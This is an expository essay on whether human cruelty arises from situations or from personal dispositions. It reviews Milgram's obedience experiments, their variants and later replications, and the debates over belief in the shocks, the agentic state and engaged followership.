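# Situational versus dispositional origins of human cruelty

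## What the question asks and how evidence can answer it

Psychologists, historians and philosophers have argued since the Second World War about where human cruelty comes from. The dispositional view is that most of it comes from a small number of people with unusual personalities. The situational view is that most of it comes from ordinary people under particular conditions, such as orders, peer pressure or war. For example, one prison guard might burn a prisoner with a cigarette because he likes to watch him flinch, while another guard in the same prison beats a prisoner because the commandant told him to, and feels sick about it afterwards. Dismissing the first guard would stop the burns, but dismissing the second might achieve nothing, since the commandant could find a replacement.

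Cruelty here means knowingly inflicting serious suffering on someone, whether for pleasure, for a goal or under orders. Burning someone for pleasure is enjoyed cruelty, and beating someone under orders is ordered cruelty. Cruelty is instrumental when it serves a goal, as when a loan shark breaks a debtor's fingers so that other debtors pay up. He need not enjoy it, and nobody told him to do it. Real cases often mix these types. A man under orders may add blows of his own, and the ruler who gave the orders may have had a goal, a taste for suffering, or both.

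Part of the answer follows from these definitions, since enjoyed cruelty requires someone who enjoys it and ordered cruelty requires an order. Two questions remain open: how much of the world's cruelty is of each kind, and whether people who hurt others under orders or for a goal differ from those who would not do so in the same position.

A disposition is a lasting tendency of a person, such as a personality trait or a settled conviction. A situation is the set of circumstances acting on the person at the time, such as orders, peers, roles and the distance of the victim. The two can interact, so that the same circumstances affect people differently (a brutal order makes one conscript comply and another desert). They can also be hard to separate because of self-selection, in which people with certain dispositions seek out certain situations. If a prison service attracts applicants who like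 to dominate others, its guards will be harsh, and an observer could easily attribute that harshness to the job when the applicants already had it.

### From a type of person to the power of circumstances

After 1945, researchers first looked for a type of person. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford tried to identify people who would be receptive to fascist propaganda. They theorized that a child who has to submit to domineering parents becomes an adult who clings to the strong and despises the weak. On their questionnaire, the F-scale (F for fascist), people agreed or disagreed with statements, including one that the country needed "fewer laws and agencies, and more courageous, tireless, devoted leaders". The statements named no minority group because the scale was meant to measure prejudice without appearing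 to (Baars and Scheepers, 1993). The scale covered nine components, including conventionality, submission to authority and aggression on authority's behalf.

The book had great influence and serious faults. Martin (2001), in *The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later*, traces the worst of them to how Adorno and his colleagues turned scores into personality types. They labelled the top quarter of scorers "Highs", contrasted them with low scorers, and left the people in the middle out of most analyses, which makes a difference of degree look like a difference of kind. Most of the coders who rated the interviews either knew who had scored high or rated a whole interview at once, so a single impression could influence every rating. When Mack, the book's model high scorer, disagreed with the statement about devoted leaders, Adorno and his colleagues decided that the statement was uncomfortably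 true of him. If disagreement can be interpreted this way, no answer can count against the theory. The F-scale also recorded opinions, so a high score is not evidence that the person has hurt anybody.

In the 1960s attention moved to circumstances. Scientific American's *The Psychology of Tyranny* dates the change to 1961, when the philosopher Hannah Arendt watched the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, and found him disturbingly ordinary. Around the same time Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran experiments in which many participants gave another person what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) notes that these experiments and a mock prison at Stanford in 1971 came to dominate the psychology of tyranny, but it disputes the usual reading of both.

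### Measuring persons against situations

Much of the dispute concerns one statistic, the correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, uses the example of sociability. If people who score higher on a sociability test go to more parties, r is positive, and if scores are unrelated to party-going, r is near zero.

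Suppose 100 people score in the upper half on the test and 100 in the lower half, and that half of all 200 go to parties regularly. With r = 0, 50 of the high scorers go regularly. With r = .20, 60 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers do. With r = .40, the numbers are 70 and 30. (For even splits like this one, the share of high scorers who go regularly is 50% plus half of r.) Someone who guessed from the test alone would therefore be right 70% of the time at r = .40, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

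Mischel (1968), in *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed decades of research and found that personality questionnaires correlated at only about .20 to .30 with nearly anything measured by other means. He called this the "personality coefficient", and Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed ceiling to .40. Behaviour in one setting was also a poor guide to behaviour in another. Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach* gives the classic example of Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of schoolchildren, in which a child's willingness to cheat on a test was almost useless for predicting whether the same child would steal money. Mischel (2009) later wrote that he had upset his colleagues by blaming the field's assumptions as well as its methods. He meant the assumption that people keep a stable rank order from one situation to the next, so that the most honest child in the classroom is also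 the most honest in the playground.

A trait that correlates .30 with behavior leaves much of that behavior unexplained, but the unexplained part reflects other traits, measurement error and chance as well as the situation. Many psychologists nevertheless concluded from such low correlations that situations mostly determine behavior. Finding out how strong situations are required measuring their effects on the same scale as those of traits.

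In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated correlations from the results of some of the most famous experiments in social psychology. People were less likely to help someone in distress when they were in a hurry (r = −.39) or when more bystanders were present (−.38). People offered a bigger incentive to say something false changed their attitudes less afterwards (−.36). In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed more when the victim was more isolated (.42) and when the authority was closer (.36). These situational effects were about as strong as the correlations that had supposedly shown personality to be weak.

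All of these are large by the standards of psychology. A 2003 review by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota, as reported in the W. W. Norton chapter, put the average effect in social psychology at .21, with about two thirds of effects between .06 and .36. In personality research, *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016) collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) and found a median of .19, with only a quarter above .29. Experiments become famous partly because their effects are large, and *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) warns that a correlation of .40 or more is probably a gross overestimate that will seldom survive a large sample or a replication. This warning applies to the figure for Milgram's isolated victims as much as to the figures for traits.

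Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, adds that a correlation of about .40 may be the most one can expect when behaviour has several causes. If six independent causes contribute equally and together fully explain a behaviour, each correlates with it at 1/√6, or .41. He regards the old debate as over and rejects the idea that persons and situations compete for a fixed total of influence. He prefers the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula, B = f(P, S), in which behaviour is a function of the person and the situation.

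There are good reasons not to apply any of these numbers directly to massacres or torture. Baumeister (2020), in *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?*, argues that experiments can establish that a cause works but are mostly useless for predicting how strong it is in ordinary life, because the experimenter has screened out everything else and the effect often comes out too large. The effect could also come out too small, because no laboratory can impose months of propaganda or the threat of a firing squad. A correlation also depends on the range of people and conditions being compared. The situation will look weak if the two conditions differ only mildly, and callousness will look weak if the sample contains no very callous people. The question of whether situation or disposition matters more therefore has no single numerical answer that holds everywhere.

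Intuition doesn't settle the question either. Situationists hold that people habitually explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, which they call the fundamental attribution error. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) described Milgram's procedure, without its results, to 564 Polish adults. They asked at what point on a scale that ran to 450 volts the average participant would stop, and at what point the respondents themselves would. Respondents who had never heard of the experiment said 161 volts for the average person and 94 for themselves. The 89 who had heard of it said 203 and 111. Those who knew of the experiment expected more obedience from other people, but the difference in what respondents expected of themselves was not statistically significant. Funder doubts that people always underestimate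 situations. If they did, he argues, they would constantly be surprised at how easily a small change at home or in a classroom improves behaviour, but they are more often surprised at how little a large effort achieves.

### How a high average and large differences fit together

A result like "most people obeyed" doesn't show that personality hardly mattered, because a situation can change everyone's behavior while leaving the differences between people intact. For example, suppose five people would stop giving shocks at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 volts with a mild experimenter. If an insistent experimenter gets each of them to go 150 volts further, they stop at 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400. The average doubles from 150 to 300, which is a large effect of the situation, but the gap between the most and least compliant is still 200 volts and the five are in the same order. Funder makes the same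 point with talkativeness. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the person who talks most at the party probably also talks most in the queue.

If the insistent experimenter raises each person's stopping point by 400 volts instead, all five reach the 450-volt end of the scale. Their results are then identical, but the people may still differ, since the one who would have stopped at 50 may need much less encouragement to refuse than the others.

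The same holds for the obedience rate, the share of participants who give every shock the experiment calls for. Even a rate of 60%, which seems to favour the situational explanation, means that 40% of participants did something else under the same pressure. That is close to the greatest variation a yes-or-no measure allows (the maximum is at 50%). Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, point out that behaviour in Milgram's supposedly overpowering situation varied a great deal, and that Milgram himself was sure obedience had a "complex personality basis", which he admitted he had not found.

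If every man in a military unit hears the same order to shoot, the order cannot correlate with who shoots, because it doesn't vary. Personality might then account for much of the difference between the men, even though perhaps nobody would have fired without the order. Why a massacre happened is a separate question from why one man took part and his neighbour did not, and quite a lot of the dispute over situation and disposition comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

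Time matters as well. A single act is a poor test of a disposition, because accidents of the moment cancel out only over many acts. If any one act correlates with any other at r, then the average of k acts correlates with the average of k others at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .20 and 20 acts, that gives .83. An obedience experiment observes one session, while a camp guard's record may cover years, so traits could plausibly predict the record much better than the session. (A guard's circumstances may also stay the same for years, and their effects accumulate too.)

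### What each view predicts

Four kinds of observation help to tell the explanations apart.

| What to look at | If dispositions matter most | If situations matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour when conditions change | Small: the same few people do harm in most conditions | Large, and in nearly everyone |
| Differences between people within one condition | Wide, and predictable from traits measured earlier | Narrow, or unrelated to earlier traits |
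| Concentration of the harm | A few people do most of it, even where many had the chance | Harm is spread roughly in line with opportunity |
| Perpetrators before the event | Already unlike their peers | Much like peers of the same age, sex and background |

If situation and disposition interact, the harm people do would vary greatly between conditions and widely among people in the same condition, and traits would predict harm under some conditions but not others. Haslam and Reicher defend a view of this sort in *Beyond the banality of evil*. They argue that perpetrators act with thought and conviction, and reject the idea that ordinary people commit atrocities without awareness or choice.

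None of the four observations is decisive alone. Harm may be concentrated in a few men because they were assigned to the machine guns. Perpetrators may look like their peers because the available records cover age and occupation but not callousness. And "ordinary" often describes a group's average, so a few very unusual members could still do much of the damage.

Experiments are best at measuring the effect of a change in conditions. When researchers assign people to conditions at random, self-selection cannot explain the difference between the conditions, though it can still affect who volunteers for the study. But researchers cannot ethically allow real cruelty in a laboratory, so evidence on who does most of the harm, and on what those people were like beforehand, has to come mainly from court trials, archives and interviews. Self-selection is a constant concern with this evidence, and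 conscripts make a better test than volunteers because they did not choose to join the army or where it posted them.

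## What the obedience experiments found

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, in 23 versions with 780 participants. He recruited members of the general public, nearly all of them men, and paid them $4.50 each to take part in what he told them was a study of punishment and learning. He wanted to know whether they would go on hurting someone because an authority told them to.

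### A session step by step

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the version of the experiment that became Milgram's standard. The participant and an actor posing as a second volunteer drew for roles. The experimenter, also an actor, had rigged the draw so that the participant always became the "teacher" and the supposed volunteer the "learner". The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair. The learner mentioned a mild heart condition and asked how strong the shocks would be, and the experimenter answered curtly that they were painful but not dangerous.

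In the next room, the participant sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ranged from "slight shock" through "danger: severe shock" to "XXX". The participant received a real 45-volt shock as a sample, which helped make the machine convincing. He had already been paid, so refusing would not have cost him any money.

The participant tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) lists five steps in each round: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. After every mistake by the learner, the participant had to move one switch higher.

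The learner received no shocks, and his protests came from a tape. At 150 volts and again at 195 he complained that his heart was bothering him. At 300 volts he refused to cooperate, and after that he only screamed, until he went silent after 345 volts. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and keep going. The session ended once the participant had given the 450-volt shock three times.

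If the participant objected, the experimenter had four prods to use in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". He could also reply that the shocks would cause no permanent tissue damage, or that the participant must go on whether the learner liked it or not. A participant who still refused after the fourth prod counted as disobedient.

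In this version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) gave every shock. In an otherwise similar version without the heart condition, 25 of 40 did. Psychiatrists who had read a description of the procedure expected about one person in a thousand to give them all.

Milgram adjusted his procedure to get a high rate of obedience, so the 65% figure is not a constant of human nature. He thought that a low rate would surprise nobody, and he used pilot studies to find conditions under which most people would comply. In one pilot, participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and almost all of them went to the end. With a rate near 100%, he could not have detected anything that raised obedience further, so he added some protest from the learner. Edward E. Jones, who reviewed Milgram's first paper for a journal and rejected it, called the experiment at best a "triumph of social engineering". The remark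 is fair, but Milgram also showed that the wall, the script and the machine matter, since changing them changed how many people obeyed.

### What raised and lowered obedience

In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry confirmed the counts for every version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. (This is Nick Haslam, not the Alexander Haslam who writes with Stephen Reicher.) The table shows nine of the versions.

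| Version | What differed | Gave every shock | Obedience rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice feedback | Learner in the next room, within earshot | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | Learner sits close to the participant | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Touch | Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Absent experimenter | Experimenter gives his instructions, then leaves | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
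| Rebelling peers | Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Another person presses the lever | Participant only reads out the word pairs | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Friend or relative | Learner is someone the participant knows | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Free choice | Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Conflicting instructions | Experimenter says stop, learner asks to continue | 0 of 20 | 100% (obeying meant stopping) |

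Small differences between these rows mean little. When 25 of 40 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%. When Milgram repeated his standard version and changed only the actors, 20 of 40 people obeyed instead of 26. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 25 to 4, or from 25 to 1.

A more serious problem is that the experimenter's behaviour changed over the nine months in which Milgram ran the versions one after another. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied the archive, found that in the early versions the experimenter stopped the session after the fourth prod failed. By the time Milgram tested women, in one of the last versions, the experimenter was much more persistent and told one participant 26 times to continue. The women's obedience rate was 65%, the same as the men's in the standard version, but the women were probably under more pressure.

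The drift cannot explain the low obedience rate with friends and relatives, however. Milgram ran that version last, when the experimenter was probably at his most insistent, yet 17 of 20 participants refused to continue. Milgram called it as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as one could find, but he left it out of his book. Russell thinks he feared how critics of the experiments' ethics would react, since one of the pairs was a father and son.

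### Why the free-choice result matters most

Someone who gives a 450-volt shock under orders might do it because of the orders, or he might already have wanted to hurt someone and welcomed the excuse. Both men press the same switches, so the obedience rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The free-choice version of the experiment makes it possible to separate them, at least roughly, because it removed the orders and kept nearly everything else. The participant still had the machine, a man strapped to a chair and a scientific justification for hurting him, and nobody would have stopped him from giving the maximum shock.

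Without orders, one participant in 40 gave the maximum shock, compared with 25 in 40 when the experimenter gave orders. If the two groups were similar, about 24 of those 25 would not have done it without being told to. Most of the cruelty Milgram observed was therefore a response to orders, and a hidden taste for cruelty in the average person explains very little of it.

The conflicting-instructions version supports this. The learner himself asked for the shocks to continue, which gave participants a strong excuse to go on, but nobody went to the end once the experimenter had said to stop. In another version, the participant and two actors each proposed a shock level, and the lowest proposal was used. The actors proposed a higher level every time, so the participant could hold the voltage down by naming a low number, and 33 of the 40 participants kept it below 450 volts.

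Milgram's free-choice result does not rule out the dispositional view that a few unusual people do much of the world's harm. The count includes only people who reached 450 volts, so it would miss someone who enjoyed giving moderate shocks and then stopped. A group of 40 is also too small to show much about rare personalities. If one person in a hundred had a strong taste for cruelty, a group that size would include no such person about two times in three.

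The result also doesn't explain why 25 participants obeyed the order and 15 did not. They may have differed in deference, sympathy or stubbornness, which may not show when there is no order to obey or refuse.

### What the combined data show

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying whoever was in charge. Of the 740 participants in the pooled versions, 323 (43.6%) gave every shock. This is a better summary than the famous 65%, but it still depends on which versions Milgram happened to run. If he had run ten more with rebelling peers, the average would be much lower.

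They then described each version by 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of full obedience with the others held constant. Eight features had a statistically reliable effect.

Letting participants choose the shock level had the strongest effect, cutting the odds of full obedience by a factor of about 16. Having peers who rebelled cut them by a factor of about 12. Obedience also fell when two experimenters contradicted each other, when the experimenter was out of the room, and when the learner was closer or was a friend or relative. It rose when someone else pressed the lever.

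The eighth effect was higher obedience when an apparent fellow participant took over the experimenter's role, although one would expect people to obey a scientist more readily than a stranger. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this finding is unreliable, because some of the features nearly always occurred together, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression.

In the pooled analysis, the setting, the participant's sex and the learner's heart trouble had no significant effect on obedience, although textbooks emphasise them. Psychologists have often cited the drop from Yale's rate in a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people obeyed, as proof that prestige matters. Features relating to the experimenter and to the learner predicted obedience about equally well, so an account that considers only the authority, or only the distance of the victim,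 misses much of what influenced people.

All 14 features together gave a Nagelkerke R² of 0.30. This measures how much better the model predicts whether someone obeyed than a guess that gives everyone the same 43.6% chance. It is 0 if the model does no better and 1 if it is always right. An R² of 0.30 does not mean that the situation accounts for 30% of obedience and personality for the other 70%.

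No description of the versions could have scored much higher. On the same counts, a model given the exact obedience rate in each of the 21 versions would reach only about 0.31, so the 14 features capture nearly all the variation between versions. The rest is variation among people who faced the same version. Some of this may be personality, but it also includes chance, whether the person believed the shocks were real, and what the experimenter said that day. Haslam and colleagues could measure none of these.

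Like a correlation, the number also depends on how much the versions differed. It doesn't measure the effect of anything they had in common, such as the laboratory, the machine with its small steps and the participant's agreement to help.

### Later versions

Milgram put people under so much stress that ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating his full procedure, and most stop it early. The usual compromise comes from Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, who published his version in 2009. The learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Burger noticed that of the 33 people in Milgram's standard version who went past this point, 26 (79%) continued to 450 volts. He therefore ended each session once it was clear whether the participant would continue after 150 volts.

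In Burger's basic version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's. Chance could easily produce a difference this large. Burger also screened out volunteers whom the stress might harm, so his sample didn't quite represent the public.

In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) ran a version of Burger's procedure in Poland with 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. Their machine had only ten buttons, and 90% of participants pressed all of them. According to Quartz's *Researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment*, the researchers sometimes made the learner a woman because they expected participants to feel a stronger taboo against hurting her. As The Psychologist points out, so few participants refused that the researchers could not tell whether the learner's sex made a difference.

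The Polish figure of 90% should be compared with the share of Milgram's participants who reached the same voltage, which was well above the 65% who went to 450 volts. It therefore doesn't show that Poles in 2015 were more obedient than Americans in 1961. If 79% of people who accept 150 volts would also go to 450, Burger's 70% becomes about 55% and the Polish 90% becomes about 71%. This conversion is shaky because it relies on 33 people from the early 1960s, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 89%. The Polish machine also had only ten buttons, so participants who pressed the last one never had to decide whether to continue after what they heard next.

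Stopping early also removes the part of the session that made Milgram's results so disturbing, when participants kept giving shocks after the person receiving them had screamed and then gone quiet. The later studies are good evidence that most people still comply with an authority who asks them to hurt someone moderately, but only indirect evidence about whether they would inflict severe harm.

In a French study published in 2012, Jean-Léon Beauvois, Didier Courbet and Dominique Oberlé did go to the top of the scale. They told participants that they were helping to test a new television game show. A host ordered them to shock another contestant, again an actor, in front of a studio audience. In the standard condition, 81% gave every shock. The host couldn't appeal to a scientific purpose, so the authority apparently doesn't need to be a scientist. Bègue and colleagues used participants from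 this study for their work on personality and obedience.

Two recent Polish studies tested features of the authority. Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, varied the location of the experiment and the justification they gave for it. Neither significantly changed participants' behavior, according to FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an online record of replications. This agrees with the pooled result for Bridgeport.

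The other study, *Authority Knows No Gender*, appeared in *Social Psychology*, and Petrova (2026) reported it in April in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*. In the laboratory experiment, which had 80 participants, 88% complied with a female experimenter and 90% with a male one. If the groups were equal in size, this is a difference of about one person. But a sample of 80 could not reliably detect a gap of ten points, so the result only rules out a large effect. *Authority Knows No Gender* also includes an online study in which 793 people imagined receiving the orders from a male or a female professor, and the professor's gender made no difference there either. This adds less evidence than the sample size implies, because people are poor at predicting their own obedience, as the low guesses in Grzyb and Dolinski's survey suggest.

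In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris count 20 replications of Milgram's work around the world, some much closer to the original than others. In one, participants followed orders to keep making discouraging remarks to a job applicant until he failed a test and lost his chance of the job. That kind of harm is easier to believe in than a lethal shock at a university.

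### Whether participants believed in the shocks

The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants had good reason to doubt the shocks. Yale was unlikely to let a researcher electrocute a man with a heart condition for a memory test, so a participant could reasonably assume the man was safe, despite the sounds through the wall. One participant gave this reason afterwards: "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble by actually giving serious physical damage". If most obedient participants believed this, the experiments would reveal little about cruelty, because cruelty requires knowing that one is causing suffering.

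Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they had "fully" or "probably" believed in the shocks. His assistant, Taketo Murata, also compared participants' belief with their behaviour, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues found it in the archive and reported it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at lower voltages on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a pattern at least this lopsided would come up about once in 200 tries. The data come from 656 questionnaires, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

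The direction of cause is uncertain. Doubting that the shocks were real may have made it easier to continue. But a man who had gone to 450 volts also had a strong motive to remember doubts he never had, because those doubts made what he had done seem harmless.

Evidence from immediately after the sessions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed recordings of 91 conversations between the experimenter and participants, held as soon as the shocks ended. Most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying that the learner wasn't really being harmed. In Hachette Learning's *Explaining Milgram*, Hollander and Turowetz argue that these participants dealt with a confusing situation by treating it as normal. But "not really harmed" can mean either that the shocks were fake or that they were real but did no lasting damage,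 which is what the experimenter had been telling them. A participant who believed the shocks were real but did no lasting damage still thought he was causing severe pain.

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to recordings of 136 sessions, which show what participants did without relying on their memories or excuses. Petrova reports that no obedient participant in these sessions followed all five steps of the memory test throughout. The obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4% of their rounds, compared with 30.6% for people who eventually quit. Most often they read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't hear it and was bound to get it wrong.

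A man might talk over the screams because he thought they were fake or because he couldn't bear to listen. Timing may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because participants broke the rules more once the protests grew loud, and those who quit were present for less of that period.

Niemi, Machery and Doris reject the idea that disbelief explains obedience. They point out that many participants were visibly distressed, which makes little sense if they thought the shocks were staged. Milgram wrote that one became a "twitching, stuttering wreck". They also find that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, which seems to contradict Perry and colleagues. The disagreement may come partly from who counts as a believer. Milgram's 80.1% includes participants who "probably" believed in the shocks, but Murata's comparison places them among the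 less convinced.

Russell has a different reply, developed with Robert Gregory. He accepts that many participants had doubts, but argues that because of the wall none of them could be certain the shocks were fake. A participant who continued on a hunch was risking another man's life, and the safe choice was to stop. Some participants reasoned this way. In the version with friends and relatives, one man said he did not believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't then continue, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

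By Russell's argument, the experiments are still a valid test of whether people will put a stranger at risk when an authority tells them to. But it does not follow that every obedient participant was cruel. A person who is fairly sure that nobody is being hurt, but accepts the risk of being wrong, is reckless, which is a different failing from knowingly causing agony.

Milgram's own data suggest that disbelief could explain only part of the obedience. About 44% of the people who returned questionnaires had given every shock, and about 20% of participants did not say that they fully or probably believed in the shocks. Even if all of that 20% had obeyed, about 24% of participants would have gone to 450 volts while thinking that the learner was at least probably in pain. This assumes that participants reported their beliefs accurately, but obedient participants who misremembered would more likely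 have exaggerated their doubts than their belief, which would make the true share higher.

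## Why participants continued or refused

Disbelief in the shocks can explain only part of the obedience in Milgram's laboratory, and psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the rest. A man about to press the 300-volt switch might feel that the experimenter is responsible for whatever happens (the agentic state), or that the research is worth the learner's pain (engaged followership). He might continue because he has already pressed 19 switches and the twentieth is only slightly worse than the last (gradual commitment). Or he might badly want to stop but be unable to say so to the experimenter's face. All four could be true of the same man, but they lead to different predictions about who obeys and what would make people stop.

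### Handing over responsibility

Milgram's explanation was that people can function in two states. In the autonomous state, they direct their own actions and feel responsible for them. In the agentic state, they see themselves as the instrument of an authority that bears the responsibility. Milgram made it easy for participants to enter this second state. According to The Psychologist, whenever a participant challenged the experimenter, the experimenter said that he was responsible for anything that happened to the learner.

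If this is what made people obey, those who obeyed should have felt less responsible than those who refused. Burger, who devised the shortened procedure, found that they did. *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) reports that only 12.2% of the people who followed his instructions to the end gave any sign of feeling responsible for the learner, compared with 66.7% of those who stopped early. In the French game show, too, obedient participants held the producer more responsible than themselves, while disobedient participants held themselves more responsible than the producer.

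Milgram's own data are less clear. After the session he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. They still defend the agentic state, because a person who has just finished hurting someone may blame himself in a way he did not while he was pressing the switches. He may also blame himself less afterwards, since he has a motive to blame someone else, so asking people after the session can't settle how responsible they felt during it.

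Another approach is to measure participants' sense of control during the act. People tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter when they feel that they caused the result. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, used this effect with 70 people in Belgium, who took turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders. Each key press produced a beep after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay. They underestimated it by about 108 milliseconds when they refused an order to give a shock and by about 77 when they obeyed one, which suggests that they felt less in control when they obeyed.

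But they also underestimated it by about 100 milliseconds when they obeyed an order *not* to give a shock, so obedience alone did not weaken the feeling of control. Causing pain might weaken it, with or without an order, but participants gave too few shocks when ordered not to for Le and Caspar to check. Earlier experiments are better evidence for Milgram's view. In them, people reported less responsibility when they caused harm under orders than when they chose their actions freely.

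The offer to take responsibility may matter less than Milgram thought. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, asked 45 people to kill live beetles in what looked like an electric grinder, though a hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. When the experimenter simply gave the instruction, 22 of 23 people complied. When he stressed that the decision was theirs, only 7 of 22 complied. In both groups, he told anyone who objected that he was responsible. Most of those who complied never objected, so they never heard this, and everyone who refused had already heard it.

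In a second experiment, people who complied reported more agency and responsibility if they thought they had killed beetles than if they had destroyed objects. The theory of the agentic state implies the reverse. But people may find it easier to accept responsibility for a dead beetle than for an electrocuted man, so this result might not apply to Milgram's experiments.

### Serving a cause

Engaged followership is the view that people harm others under an authority because they identify with its cause. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher developed it as an alternative to the agentic state. On their account, participants continued to the extent that they saw themselves as the experimenter's partners in worthwhile research, and stopped to the extent that they sided with the learner.

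In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) asked academic psychologists and first-year psychology students to read descriptions of different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more identification with the learner. However, the raters were guessing what other people had felt fifty years earlier, and the academics probably knew which versions had produced the most obedience.

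Grzyb and Dolinski think these ratings contradict the theory, because the experts expected participants in Milgram's standard version to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most participants obeyed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the theory requires only that obedience rise and fall with identification from one version to another, which can happen at any average level of identification. It is also unclear whether a given score for the learner means the same as that score for the experimenter. The objection does show that nobody could use the ratings alone to predict how many people would obey in a particular version.

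Documents in the Yale archive provide further support. For "Happy to have been of service" (2015), Alexander Haslam, Reicher and two colleagues examined Milgram's notebooks and what participants wrote after he had explained the study to them. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney write that believing the research was important reconciled participants to what they had done and even made them enthusiastic about it. Milgram wondered in his notebooks whether "cooperation" was a better word than "obedience".

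But the participants wrote after Milgram had told them how valuable the research was. Their letters show how they came to terms with the experience, and are weak evidence of what they were thinking when they reached 300 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest that appealing to science may simply have protected the participants' self-esteem. Götz and colleagues cite another analysis of the archive, which found that only a few obedient participants explained themselves by identifying with science.

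Experiments can test the idea more directly by changing how scientific the study seems. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues told some participants that they were advancing neuroscience and others that they were advancing social science, which people see as less typical of science. Everyone then did an online task modelled on Milgram's. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies but not in a third. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by late 2020, when they ran the third study. That may be so, but the effect might also be small or unreliable. In a fourth, correlational study, people who saw the research as more typical of science found it more worthwhile and trusted the researchers more, which in turn predicted how far they went.

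In the Polish experiment that varied the justification for the memory test, the alternative to science was purely commercial marketing research, and obedience was just as high. Defenders of engaged followership could reply that people identified with the marketing project instead, as the French participants may have identified with their game show. But if identification with any purpose can explain obedience, defenders have to specify in advance which causes people would refuse to serve.

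Le and Caspar measured how strongly the people giving shocks identified with the experimenter. Participants rated statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter" from 1 to 7 and were divided into a high and a low group. The two groups refused orders equally often, but even the low group averaged 4.5, so few participants can have felt hostile to the experimenter. The study is a fair test of whether people obey an experimenter because they feel close to her, but a poor test of whether they obey for a cause, because it offered nobody a cause worth hurting people for. Grzyb and Dolinski likewise argue that Haslam and Reicher wrongly combine identifying with science and identifying with the experimenter.

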